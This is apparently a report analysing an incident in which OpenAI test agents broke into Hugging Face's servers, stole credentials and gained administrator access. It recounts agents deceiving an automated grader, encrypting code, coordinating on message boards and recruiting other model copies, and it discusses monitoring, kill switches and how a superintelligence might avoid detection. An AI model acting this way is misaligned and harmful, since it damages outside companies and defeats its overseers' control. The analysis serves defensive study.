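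Hugging Face was also lucky. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but don't know which. The attack was therefore already much weaker when Hugging Face shut it down.

The company then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models available only through commercial services. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers.

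Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account in which Hugging Face adds that open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

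Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Access programs for vetted defenders could solve the same problem, but only for companies that join before they need help.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the first data extracted to the first command on Hugging Face's servers | 11.5 hours |
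| From the first command to administrator-level access in several parts of the system | Under 13 hours |
| From the first data extracted to the last recovered action | 58 hours |
| Analysis of the log with AI | Hours, instead of days |
| From the last recovered action to public disclosure | 3 days |
| From the last recovered action to the link with OpenAI | 7 days |

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used it to regain control of the server, which set off an alert at OpenAI.

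While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. It had already replaced two because of the attack. The software developer Simon Willison highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) because it was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

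### Whether ordinary precautions would have been enough

Some security practitioners consider this a familiar kind of failure that known precautions can prevent. Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, calls the route through Hugging Face's systems familiar and says its existing rules watch for such behavior. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

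They have a good case. Many workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, working Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset, and OpenAI let the June run continue after an alert. Better practice at any of these points might have stopped the attack. OpenAI itself says that basic measures, such as giving each program only the access it needs, are as important as ever.

However, the agents also used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They found another route just after OpenAI had closed one and rebuilt the server. They could try many routes at once, and ordinary precautions had to block all of them. Careful companies could plausibly have stopped these agents, but it is much less likely that every company the agents might have tried was careful enough.

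OpenAI also tested the safeguards that had been missing. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. At 1%, 700 attackers would become seven. That might still be too many, since a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, but the seven would have had far fewer discoveries to build on. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, after it knew what to look for.

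### The case against the six assumptions

Hugging Face was able to make sense of the attack using GLM-5.2, even though the attacking models were more capable. AISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but reading a record of what an attacker did is usually easier than predicting what it will do. OpenAI had the attacking models themselves and still took 11 days to notice that agents had reached the internet again.

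OpenAI already had a program for monitoring written reasoning, but had not extended it in time to the tests where it would have mattered most. Extending it did not require a better model or the cooperation of other companies. At Hugging Face, the AI found the intrusion and sped up the investigation, but the agents gained administrator-level access before anyone shut them out.

Wijk and colleagues could not fully trust the AI model they used to investigate the attack. They had about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that a malicious act was malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Their detailed counts are therefore less certain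 than the basic facts, many of which OpenAI and Hugging Face established separately.

Once a few copies of the internal model had found a reason to attack, nearly all the others accepted it, and some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. If the defenders had been copies too, they might have done the same. The model Hugging Face used as its analyst came from a different developer, but only because the other models had refused the work. Using models from different developers may not make a defense independent enough either, since Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

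Defensive coverage failed in places few people would have thought to guard. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about their test. Along the way, they used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open without a password, and an account on another company's storage service. A plan that protected only power grids, banks and hospitals would have missed all three.

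The defenders mostly had the authority they needed. Hugging Face could close its own systems and ask Modal to remove the agents from a Modal customer's program, and OpenAI could end the tests. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model. The staff who let the June run continue needed a clear rule more than they needed permission. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

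In AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted real attacks outside their exercise. In one test, an AI submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's human maintainer rejected it. The maintainer's right to refuse the code was enough, without the help of an AI as capable as the attacker. But this protection depends on someone having time to read the code carefully, which many maintainers lack.

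### A noisy and dependent attacker

A superintelligence would be much harder to stop than these agents were. They crashed a server, planned their attack on a message board that people could read, and left the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records. They worked hard to deceive an automated grader, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. A system that wanted power would have reason to avoid detection until it had copies on other computers.

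The case is less alarming as evidence about products that people can buy, because the safeguards were relaxed and the same models might have done little harm under normal conditions. It is still relevant to a misaligned superintelligence, because developers have to measure what a new model can do before they release it, and may switch off safeguards that would hide its abilities. A superintelligence could therefore have its first chance to attack under similar conditions.
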